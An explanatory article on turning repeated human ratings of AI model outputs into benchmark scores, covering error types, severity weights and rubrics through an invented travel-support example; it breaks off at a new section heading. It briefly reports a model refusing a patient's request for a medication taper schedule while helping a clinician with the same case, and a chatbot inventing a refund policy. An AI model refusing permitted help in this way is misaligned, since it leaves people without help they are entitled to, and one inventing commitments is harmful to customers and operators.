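# Constructing benchmark scores from repeated human ratings of model outputs

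## What a human-rated benchmark score consists of

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It has a fixed list of inputs, a method for judging each system's outputs, and a rule for turning the judgements into a score. Many public benchmarks come with an answer key, so a program can do the judging. A question to a customer support assistant usually has many acceptable answers and many bad ones, and no key covers them all. An operator (an organisation that deploys a model in its own product or service) can have people rate the responses instead.

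A human-rated benchmark score is computed from a table of ratings. The operator sends the same list of inputs, the prompt set, to every system under test and stores one response per prompt. Several people then rate each response. Each row of the table holds one rating, along with its system, prompt and rater. If every rater rates every response (a crossed design), then 2 systems, 200 prompts and 3 raters give 2 × 200 × 3 = 1,200 rows. Each system's benchmark score summarizes its rows in one number.

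An invented travel company will serve as the example at each step, and all figures about it are invented too. The company runs a support assistant. It has a current version, A, and a candidate version, B, and must decide which to deploy. It has collected 200 support prompts, and its raters mark errors of three grades:

- A minor error is awkward or incomplete wording.
- A major error is an instruction that the customer must later have corrected, such as the wrong form for a rebooking.
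- A critical error is a promise of a refund that the company does not owe.

In prompt 41, a customer who cancelled a hotel two days before arrival asks for the money back. The company's rules allow no refund that late. Version A explains the rule in stiff language, and version B promises a full refund. Three raters produce these six rows:

| System | Prompt | Rater | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
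| A | 41 | 1 | one minor |
| A | 41 | 2 | none |
| A | 41 | 3 | one minor |
| B | 41 | 1 | one critical |
| B | 41 | 2 | one critical |
| B | 41 | 3 | one major |

Rater 3 treated B's promise as an ordinary wrong instruction. If the company stored only the majority verdict on B, "critical", the record would look the same as if all three raters had agreed. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, illustrate this loss with two items that have the same most common label, although the votes on one lean much further towards "toxic". It is safer to keep every row and combine them later. A common way to combine them comes from machine translation, where people have rated system outputs for decades. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, convert each rater's marked errors into a number, average those numbers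 for each passage, and average the passage scores for each system.

### Why operators rate their own outputs

Rating outputs by hand takes more work than looking up public benchmark scores. The reason to do it is that an operator's tasks, errors and costs differ from those behind the public scores. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models. Some looked at leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a comprehensive public test suite to evaluate a product, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless" for that purpose. They relied mostly on human judgement, whether their own, their users' or experts'. OpenAI, which publishes its own benchmarks, makes a similar point in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025). Its general tests guide model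 development, but its internal teams have also built dozens of tests for particular products and workflows, because the general ones miss too much of what matters there.

Results can fail to carry over even between deployments of the same kind. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) tested the same configuration change in three deployments. The system's accuracy at recognising what users wanted rose by 4.6 percentage points in the first, fell by 3.4 in the second and did not change in the third. Testing only the first would have wrongly suggested making the change everywhere.

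Most public benchmarks count right and wrong answers. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) object that this ignores how serious each error is. In their example, a coding agent that deletes a production database has made a far worse error than one that misspells a command. One of van der Maden's interviewees, who works on medical transcription, said that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

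The travel company's critical error has a real precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The sum is small, but a chatbot can give the same reply to any number of customers. By mid-2026, courts, regulators and insurers were all making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots had invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*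 (2026).

The objection to in-house benchmarks is mainly practical. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts that they should be more relevant, but an institution would have to rerun them for each new model release and revise them whenever products or regulations change. Human rating adds to the expense. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that it costs more than $1,000 and takes several days per thousand outputs. The financial-services paper proposes combining public benchmarks for preliminary screening and keeping internal evaluation as a later step. That seems the right approach, because an operator can use public scores to cut twenty candidate models to two or three and then spend its raters' time on those.

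### Where the variation in a rating comes from

Suppose the travel company runs its benchmark twice without changing either version, and A wins the first time and B the second. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, starts with this kind of reversal and traces it to the measurement procedure. The quality of the system is only one of several things that affect a rating.

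The company wants to measure the difference between systems, such as B inventing refunds when A does not. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Both systems can state when check-in opens, and both struggle with a three-leg booking whose middle flight has disappeared. Hard prompts don't distort the comparison as long as A and B answer the same ones. But a system can also be unusually good or bad at particular prompts. If A is strong on cancellations and B on lost luggage, the mix of prompts determines which one scores higher.

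Raters differ in strictness. One of the company's raters marks every stiff phrase, while another lets most of them pass. In the study by Song and colleagues, one of eight professional Chinese-to-English translators marked so many more errors than the others that the researchers dropped every passage this person had rated, leaving 220 of 377. Strictness can also change with the subject. A rater who once worked at a ticket desk may be lenient in general but strict about rebooking advice. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) reports that when people scored teachers' answers to classroom scenarios, their strictness varied between scenarios more than that of the automated scorers.

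The model's answers also vary randomly, so a single attempt can give a misleading impression of the model. If the company sends prompt 41 to version B again, B may explain the rule correctly this time. In one experiment, Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model that newer ones have since overtaken, the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of the programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries in the competition that first set the task. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, where 0.8 would normally count as a large effect.

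The remaining disagreement is noise. Some of it comes from carelessness, as when a tired rater skips a sentence or clicks the wrong grade, but some does not. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates lapses of attention from real differences in how people interpret the task, and both from the effect of a form that accepts only one answer when the rater finds two reasonable. If B had written that a refund "should normally be possible", a careful rater might hesitate between major and critical, and the form would record only the grade they happened to choose.

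Some of these sources of variance can't be told apart in the table unless the company collects repeated ratings or responses. If rater 3 is lenient about all hotel cancellations, that will show in the ratings of both A and B on those prompts. But if rater 3 was lenient only about B's response to prompt 41, one rating can't show whether that was a considered view or a slip. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that such an interaction can't be separated from noise while each cell of the table holds a single observation. To separate them, the company would have to show rater 3 the same response again. To measure the model's randomness, it would have to collect several responses to the same prompt. These remedies differ in price, so it is worth estimating how much of the variance each source contributes before buying more data.

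### When raters agree and are wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than rater noise. A score is valid if it measures the quality or cost that the operator cares about. Stanford AIMS Lab compares a reliable but invalid score to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. An unreliable score cannot be valid, just as a thermometer whose readings jump around at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense.

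Suppose the travel company's raters have instructions that contain last year's refund rules, which allowed refunds up to the day before arrival. All three raters would pass B's promise as correct and mark down A for refusing. They would agree completely, but the score would favour the version that will cost the company money. Hiring ten more raters with the same instructions would make the wrong result more stable. Raters of the Air Canada reply could have gone wrong in the same way, since only someone who also read the linked page would have caught the reply's error.

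Real ratings can diverge just as much. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. On coherence, both panels' averages were reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean no rater noise. Yet the two sets of averages were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores depended somewhat on the article being summarised, but not detectably on the system that wrote the summary. In the experts' scores, the choice of system explained between 18 and 34 per cent of the variation.

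An operator with only the crowd panel would have seen consistent raters but had no usable comparison of the 16 systems. Narayanan does not say the experts were right, and unlike the crowd, the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second. Still, the 0.83 measured only the raters' consistency, so an operator has to establish validity by other means, for instance by comparing ratings with the written policy or with what complaints have cost.

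### Marked errors, scale scores and preferences

What a rater records limits what the operator can later compute. Marked errors are the most detailed kind of record. Translation researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes the usual conversion, in which each error adds a penalty that depends on its category and severity. The text's score is the sum of these penalties, so lower is better. With this data, the travel company can count B's false refund promises, find the responses that contain them and, once it has put a price on them, calculate what they cost.

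Raters miss errors. When two translations of the same text contained the same error, the translators studied by Song and colleagues marked it consistently only 27 per cent of the time in Chinese-to-English work and 45 per cent in English-to-German. When they saw both translations together, the figures rose to 68 and 79 per cent. A system can therefore lose points for an error that the same rater missed in another system's output.

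A number on a scale is quicker to give and can cover qualities that no error list captures, such as warmth. But people use scales differently. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of raters scored responses from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using detailed criteria and a model answer. They gave the same score 52.2 per cent of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1 per cent of the time. They agreed most on the worst responses. Averaging such scores also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has checked. In translation research, according to Song and colleagues, scores from 0 to 100 were reliable when each item had 15 or more judgements, but as the systems improved, the method came to rank good human translations below machine output. A low score also doesn't identify the fault. A legal-research practitioner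 made the same complaint to van der Maden and colleagues about thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In a preference rating, the rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that assessors tend to agree more on these choices than on absolute grades, since only the order matters. Song and colleagues found only a slight gain with professional translators. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, preferences scored 0.24 in both language pairs, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for errors marked one translation at a time. Preferences cost about a third less, and they ranked nine of ten pairs of systems in the same order as the marked errors did, with no clear preference in the tenth.

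Preferences suit an operator that only wants to know which version people like better. They rank the versions but don't show how much each version's errors cost the company. Say the raters prefer A on 120 of the 200 prompts and B on 80. If B lost its 120 over stiff wording, and A's 80 losses include six replies promising refunds that the company does not owe, then the raters preferred the version that costs the company more. A preference for A on prompt 41 would look the same if both versions had promised the refund and A had only been more polite. A finer scale with "much better" as an option hints at the size of the gap, but not at how much money it represents. Raters also have to compare each new version with the old ones, so the number of pairs rises from one with two versions to ten with five.

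Some rating methods combine these forms. Under the instructions reproduced in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), raters first identify minor and major errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Song and colleagues had raters mark errors in two translations side by side. This method gave the highest agreement of the three they tested (0.25 and 0.36) but lacks the price advantage of plain preferences.

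The travel company needs to know how serious its assistant's mistakes are, so it has raters mark errors. It first defines the metric, which is the list of errors and the weight of each. It then chooses the prompts and raters, decides how many ratings to buy, combines the ratings into a score, and checks how far the raters agree. It compares A with B only after these steps.

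## Defining the errors and weighting them by cost

The list of errors comes before the weights, because nobody can price an error that has no definition.

### From real failures to a list of errors

The travel company starts with past conversations that led to complaints, refunds, or bookings that staff had to correct. For each one, someone writes down what the reply got wrong and what happened as a result. Both the severities and the weights will depend on these consequences. *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice unstated problems in professional work, also ties each of its mandatory criteria to a consequence. In one personnel case, a response must not suggest collecting feedback from colleagues, because an employee who is ready to sue will argue that the reviews reflect personal bias. People can agree that this suggestion would go wrong even if they disagree about the ideal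 answer.

The company then sorts the failures into types. If one type is too broad, it takes in errors that should be counted separately. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark errors in machine translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. With a standard list of types, 60 per cent of the 6,113 errors were labelled "mistranslation", which the annotators used for anything that fitted nowhere else, including wrong dialects, mangled proverbs and missing honorifics. After the researchers redrew the list, the largest type held 14.8 per cent. A type called "wrong information" would be too broad for the travel company, since it would cover both a false refund promise and a wrong check-in time. The company settles on four types: false commitment, wrong instruction, missing information and poor wording.

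Some phrases will still fit two error types, so raters need a rule to avoid penalizing the same words twice. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of machine translation at Google, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) told raters to mark only the most severe error in such a phrase. If the errors were equally severe, raters chose the type listed first.

Severity is a separate question from type, and the company answers it by consequence. General definitions leave the difficult cases open, so each grade needs at least one borderline example with a ruling:

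| Severity | Consequence | Borderline example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The customer gets the right result, with some annoyance | The wording is so stiff that the customer can't tell whether the company has refused the refund | Major, because the customer will have to ask |
| Major | Staff must correct something | The reply names the wrong form but links to the right one | Major, because many customers will look for the form it names |
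| Critical | The company may owe something that its rules do not grant | A refund "should normally be possible" | Critical, because a customer could rely on it |

Rater 3, who treated B's promise on prompt 41 as an ordinary wrong instruction, would have found the answer in the last row.

### Errors of omission

Raters who highlight faulty words will overlook whatever the response leaves out. In translation, raters can find omissions by checking the original text, and *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a rating tool with a "missing" marker for them to select. A support reply has no original to check against, so the company has to list the facts that a good response to each prompt must contain. For example, if a customer has 14 days to claim for a cancelled flight and a courteous reply never mentions the deadline, the customer can lose the whole claim.

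The wording of the instructions can also hide omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on 60 medical scenarios and scored omissions separately from errors. In one scenario, a patient with ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left, and no psychiatrist available for six weeks, asks how to reduce the dose safely. One model refused to give a schedule in all five of its scored responses, but gave one when a psychiatrist presented the same case. Across the study, a model grader that followed a detailed protocol found harmful omissions in 551 responses. A second grader, using the study's rubric, found none in 477 of them (86.6 per cent). Two physicians who applied that rubric to a sample agreed with the second grader about as closely as they agreed with each other. Gringras traces the problem to a question in the rubric that limits the harm score of any refusal that refers the user to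 help, so a better rater with the same instructions would have made the same mistake.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics and its weights

The travel company doesn't have to invent the arithmetic. MQM, the translation scheme, has two components, which Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe. The first is a catalogue of error types under seven headings, from which each user picks the ones that matter. The second is a scoring model. Each error type has a weight and each severity a multiplier, so the penalty for a text is

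penalty = sum over all marked errors of (type weight × severity multiplier).

According to *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, the type weight is 1 by default and the multipliers are 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for the highest grade. The tutorial warns that no set of weights suits every purpose, because an error may be critical in one project and minor in another.

Freitag and colleagues adapted the scheme for comparing translation systems in general. Professional translators marked errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition, sentence by sentence, with these weights:

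| Severity | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

A major error may mislead the reader and adds 5 points to the score. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, and adds 1 point. Raters can also use "neutral" to record a personal preference without affecting the score. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1 points because a program can easily correct them, so they only separate systems that are otherwise equal. A missing comma that changes the meaning, such as the one in "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and adds 5 points. Raters use "non-translation" when a passage is too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. The passage then scores 25 points, the same as five major errors, because raters mark at most five errors per passage.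 A passage with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

The researchers left out the "critical" grade that many versions of MQM include. They argue that what counts as critical usually depends on the application, and that for general translation the line between major and critical would be highly subjective. That reasoning doesn't apply to an operator, which has one application and can find out which errors do disproportionate harm there.

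Operators have no standard weight for critical errors to borrow. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a translation competition, gives them 10 points in its formula, while *MQM-APE* (2024) and Magdy and colleagues use 25. An older version of the MQM standard, which Freitag and colleagues summarise, recommended 100 for a critical error and 10 for a major one. Weights for the lower grades have changed less, and *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) still uses 0, 1 and 5.

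### Weights from costs

An operator can instead work out what an error of each grade costs on average. The travel company has records of repeat contacts and refunds, and from them it makes these (invented) estimates:

| Severity | What follows on average | Cost per error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 customer in 10 contacts staff, at $8 per contact | $0.80 | 1 |
| Major | 1 customer in 2 contacts staff, at $8 per contact | $4 | 5 |
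| Critical | 1 customer in 5 obtains an undeserved refund, averaging $100 | $20 | 25 |

The weights come out at 1:5:25, the same as the MQM defaults, but each now has a reason that readers can check and dispute. The estimates leave out customers who leave without complaining, and the last row depends on a guess about how many people will insist on a promised refund. Court awards such as the one against Air Canada show what one promise can cost, but not what share of customers will pursue one.

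Suppose the company has combined its raters' marks into one set of error counts per version over the 200 prompts. Version A has 60 minor errors, 10 major and no critical ones. Version B has 20 minor, 6 major and 2 critical.

- Penalty for A: 60 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 0 × 25 = 110
- Penalty for B: 20 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 100

B scores better than A. Each penalty point represents $0.80, so the penalties amount to $88 for A and $80 for B per 200 conversations, a difference of 4 cents per conversation.

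### The break-even weight

B's lead depends on the weight of a critical error, which is the least certain of the three estimates. If a critical error weighs *c* points and the other weights stay fixed, B's penalty is 50 + 2*c*. This equals A's penalty of 110 when *c* is 30, and A is the better version when *c* is higher.

The company's estimate was 25, so a modest error would reverse the result. The schemes from translation disagree about the winner:

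| Minor : major : critical | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 5 : 10 | 110 | 70 | B |
| 1 : 5 : 25 | 110 | 100 | B |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | 160 | 280 | A |

If the company is also unsure of the weight of a major error, *m*, it can compare 60 + 10*m* with 20 + 6*m* + 2*c*. A is better whenever *c* is more than 20 + 2*m*. This threshold is 30 at *m* = 5, as found above, and 40 at *m* = 10.

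A report that says only "B scored 100 and A scored 110" hides all this. The break-even point belongs beside the scores, in units that the reader can judge. "Critical errors must weigh more than 30" means little to a manager. A weight of 30 corresponds to $24, and with refunds averaging $100 the company would reach it if 24 per cent of false promises led to a payment. So the report could read:

B has the lower penalty, 100 versus 110, if one in five customers falsely promised a refund gets the money. A has the lower penalty if more than about one in four do. We have no reliable figure for this share.

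After reading this, a manager may well check a few dozen old refund disputes before replacing A. The result also depends on only two critical errors. If B had made a third, its penalty would be 125, and A would lead at the original weights. The section on comparing systems covers how much such small counts can vary.

The company should set its weights, and record where they came from, before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, someone who favours one version can choose a defensible weight that makes it win.

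### When the cost is harm to people

Some errors cause harm that can't be priced in money, so in medicine, benchmark builders ask clinicians to grade the harm a piece of advice could do. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, had clinicians sort unsound recommendations into the World Health Organization's grades of mild, moderate, severe and death. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, went further and had physicians rate nearly every action a model might plausibly recommend.

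The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. For each case, the researchers asked eight models for both good and bad recommendations, which produced 17,278 suggestions in total. Merging near-duplicates left 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing the others' ratings, for a total of 12,747 annotations.

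The physicians used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines two established instruments. One asks whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, and the other grades harm by severity. The distance from the midpoint gives the severity, and the direction shows whether the error lies in omitting the action or in recommending it:

| Rating | Judgement | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
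| 9, 8, 7 | The model should recommend the action | Omitting it | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The model should not recommend the action | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

This design puts omissions and wrong advice on a single scale, which is hard to do with a list of highlighted errors. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, so recommending an expensive but harmless test lowers a model's score only slightly.

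In NOHARM, an action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise the researchers lowered it by one grade. They did this because severe errors carry the most weight and physicians' judgements of severe harm are noisy. The rule guards against a single alarmed rater, but it also allows one lenient or badly informed rater to prevent a severe grade. Under this rule, rater 3's lone "major" on prompt 41 would reduce the penalty for B's promise from 25 points to 5, although the company's policy makes it critical. Requiring unanimity suits questions on which experts can reasonably differ, but where a written rule settles the matter, the company should correct any rating that contradicts it.

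### NOHARM's score and what it found

NOHARM's main measure is a severity-weighted F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model can't offset dangerous omissions with a few safe recommendations. The weighted version counts each action in proportion to its harm: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Uncertain actions get a one-third weighting, and a partly correct recommendation earns half credit.

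In an invented case, three actions are appropriate. Omitting the first would cause severe harm, the second moderate harm and the third mild harm. A model recommends the second and third, omits the first and adds nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 1. Without weights, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. With weights of 24, 8 and 1, its recall is (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1) = 0.27 and its F1 falls to 0.43.

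Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. A model grader compared the responses with the physicians' ratings. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors, so a benchmark that counted only bad advice would have missed most of them.

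The share of omissions depends partly on the scoring. The grader often recorded an omission when a response implied an action without stating it, and many of the omitted actions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would not expect in such a reply. The researchers treat the harm rates as indicators for this set of cases, not as estimates of what happens to patients. Even so, the 80 per cent figure is a warning for any operator whose list of errors includes only incorrect statements.

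### Weights chosen for a stable ranking

NOHARM's physicians decided which errors were mild, moderate or severe, but they did not set the weights. Those came from a search for weights under which the ranking of models would be stable, and they count a severe error as three times as bad as a moderate one and 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Freitag and colleagues had chosen their weight of 5 for major errors in a similar way. They fixed the weight for minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and measured how stable the ranking of systems remained under resampling for each. Resampling means randomly drawing a new set from the collected data, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculating the scores. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

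Wu and colleagues compared the ranking under each set of weights with the rankings under slightly different sets. They measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The lowest weights that reached 0.95 were 1:8:24.

Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, applied the idea to individual translations of emotional social media posts. They preferred weights of 1:5:10 because the resulting rankings had an average similarity of 0.27 across random samples, compared with about 0.05 for the three alternatives. A similarity of 1 would mean identical rankings, so even with these weights the rankings were far from stable.

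A researcher who compares systems without a particular use in mind has no cost to look up, and a ranking that changes with every small adjustment to the weights isn't useful. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights match the costs. In the running example, B wins at every critical weight from 5 to 29, and A wins at every weight above 30. The ranking is stable within each range, so a search of the kind used for NOHARM could settle in either.

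Another drawback of resampling is that it tends to favour low weights for rare errors. Suppose that each of the travel company's errors falls on a different prompt, and the company resamples its 200 prompts many times. If a critical error weighs 5, the same as a major one, B wins about 99 times in 100. At a weight of 25, B wins about 62 times, and at 100, A wins about 86 times. The lowest weight treats an undeserved refund as an ordinary wrong instruction, but it looks best by Freitag's criteria because it gives the most stable ranking and a wide gap in the scores, 110 to 60. Rare errors make a ranking unstable because a sample may contain none or several of them, which has no bearing on how much harm each one does.

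Sometimes almost any reasonable weights produce the same ranking. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests models on investment banking tasks, tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn. No model moved by more than one place, and tau never fell below 0.944. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, counting only major errors gave nearly the same ranking as the full scheme. This happens when the better systems make fewer errors of every kind. An operator can then rank its candidates without knowing the exact costs, but it still can't say how much better the winner is.

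In other cases the weights do change the ranking. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care. Weighting its four levels of urgency equally, rather than by the number of cases at each level, lowered tau to 0.818 and moved one model three places. An operator should therefore derive the weights from costs, then check whether the ranking is stable. If the order stays the same under every plausible set of weights, the operator can stop refining them. If the order changes, as it does between A and B, the operator should report the break-even point.

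### Do the costs add up?

Adding up penalties assumes that each error costs the same whatever other errors occur. Lommel and colleagues point out that translation errors are not independent or evenly spread through a text, and that some occur only because another error triggered them. Support replies have the same problem. If version A names the wrong form and therefore the wrong deadline, the customer makes one call and an agent corrects both. The two major errors would add 10 points, or $8 in the company's estimates, though together they cost about half that.

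*Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) reports that a penalty proportional to the number of errors is too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones, compared with expert judgement. The MQM tutorial attributes this to people tolerating fewer errors per page as a text gets longer. It still recommends a proportional penalty for samples close to the size for which the penalty was calibrated. Adjusting for the length of a response is part of combining the ratings.

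Many schemes also cap the penalty. Google's scheme does so by limiting each passage to five errors, and *MQM-APE* sets a minimum score of −25 per passage. Since one critical error in *MQM-APE* subtracts 25, adding four major errors to a passage that has one doesn't lower its score. This is reasonable for a text that someone will have to discard anyway, but it would be wrong for a reply that promises a refund on two separate bookings, because the company may have to pay both.

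Costs can also grow faster than the number of errors. Ten false refund promises may cost the company ten refunds, but ten thousand may lead a regulator to intervene. A fixed weight per error can't account for this, so the company needs a separate limit on how often the error may occur.

For most operators, it is enough to apply one penalty to errors that a single correction would fix, and to add the penalties for all other errors. The travel company can test this rule by pricing about 30 complete conversations directly and checking whether the summed penalties come close to those prices.

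### When one error should fail the response or the system

Weighting errors lets a version offset a serious error by making fewer minor ones. With weights of 1:5:25, avoiding 25 stiff phrases makes up for one false refund promise. Some errors should not be offset this way, such as showing one customer another customer's passport details.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a test of whether a scoring rule gives essential requirements enough weight. The person who wrote the rule picks a requirement essential to the task and works out how much of the score a response keeps if it fails only that requirement. If a correct refund decision is worth 10 points out of 40, a response that gets only the decision wrong still scores 75 per cent, and anyone reading that score would think the response was fairly good.

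*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has three levels of criteria. Ordinary criteria have weights that add up to 1, and a response earns partial credit for them. If a program lacks an essential property, a "blocker" caps its score, for example at 0.60. A program scores 0 if it fails any "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. *KWBench* is stricter. A response that fails one mandatory criterion scores 0, and one that passes them all starts at 0.40 and earns the rest from optional criteria. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a response earns no points for the shape of the part unless the planned movements of the cutting tool pass a collision check.

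A gate gives a response that misses one requirement the same score as a response that misses twenty. For this reason, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which tests models on long conversations, uses gates for only a few kinds of task. It reports two results from the same judgements: the weighted share of requirements that a response met, and whether it met all of them. The weighted share is better for ranking systems, while the all-or-nothing result shows whether someone could use the response without correcting it.

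These rules decide whether a single response fails. An operator may also want to reject a whole system for one critical error on any prompt, but the result depends heavily on luck. A system that makes such an error in one response out of every 200, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 200 prompts without one. A zero-tolerance rule could therefore pass that system and reject a safer one that happened to make a critical error during the test. Passing also doesn't show that a system never makes critical errors.

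Failing a version outright for an error makes sense when the error is illegal or its harm can't be undone, and when raters can recognise it reliably. Errors that only cost money can usually be weighted instead. The travel company rejects any version that discloses another customer's data, and it writes many extra prompts to test for this. It gives false refund promises a weight and publishes the number of them beside the score, so that a manager who would never accept two per 200 conversations can see that B made two.

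### Rubrics with positive and negative points

Some benchmarks award points for good content and deduct them for errors. The best known is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a program adds the points of every criterion that the response meets, divides by the sum of the positive points available, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

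An invented rubric for prompt 41 gives 10 points for refusing the refund correctly, 5 for explaining the rule and 5 for mentioning travel insurance, and deducts 8 for a false statement about the company's rules. A response that refuses correctly, explains the rule and makes a false statement scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.35.

Such rubrics handle omissions well, because a response that leaves something out fails to earn the points for it. Before the cut-off, the score equals 1 minus a penalty, which is the sum of the positive points missed and the negative points incurred, divided by the positive points available. In the example, that is 1 − (5 + 8) / 20. Because of the division, the same false statement lowers the score by 0.40 here but by only 0.08 on a prompt whose rubric offers 100 positive points. If the company's weights stand for dollars, the same drop in score then represents different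 dollar amounts on different prompts.

The cut-off at zero is also a problem, because it raises the score of a response that only makes the false statement from −0.40 to 0, the same as an empty reply. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, leaves its severity-weighted scores uncut because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour that negative criteria are meant to catch. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, adjusts each grade for the length of the response, averages the grades, and cuts off only the final average. A harmful answer can therefore lower the average more than an empty one can.

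None of this shows that the points are right. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model to help check the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported about 89 per cent of the clinical criteria and contradicted 28. This is good evidence for the content of the criteria, but it doesn't test how many points each deserves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that when physicians checked the original benchmark's grading, they judged only whether a response met each criterion. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. An operator that borrows such a rubric should assume that nobody has compared its points with the costs of errors.

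Rubrics also tend to reward long answers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which studies training models with rubrics, explains that rubrics list many things to include and few to avoid, so each added sentence might gain points and seldom loses many. Its remedy is to make the penalty for each violation at least as large as what the response could gain from the extra content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides the rubric into a few broad dimensions and gives each one a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for that dimension. A response can't regain that credit by adding more, although it can make up for the loss in other dimensions. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than a minimum number of criteria.

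The travel company can get the main benefit of positive points without rewarding padding. It keeps its list of errors and, for each prompt, also lists the two or three facts that a response must contain. The penalty for omitting a fact is what the omission would cost the customer or the company, measured on the same scale as every other error. A response earns no points for anything it includes.

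## Choosing the prompts, the raters and the instructions

The travel company has decided what its errors cost, but how many it finds will depend on which prompts it picks and who reads the responses.

### Sampling prompts from real use

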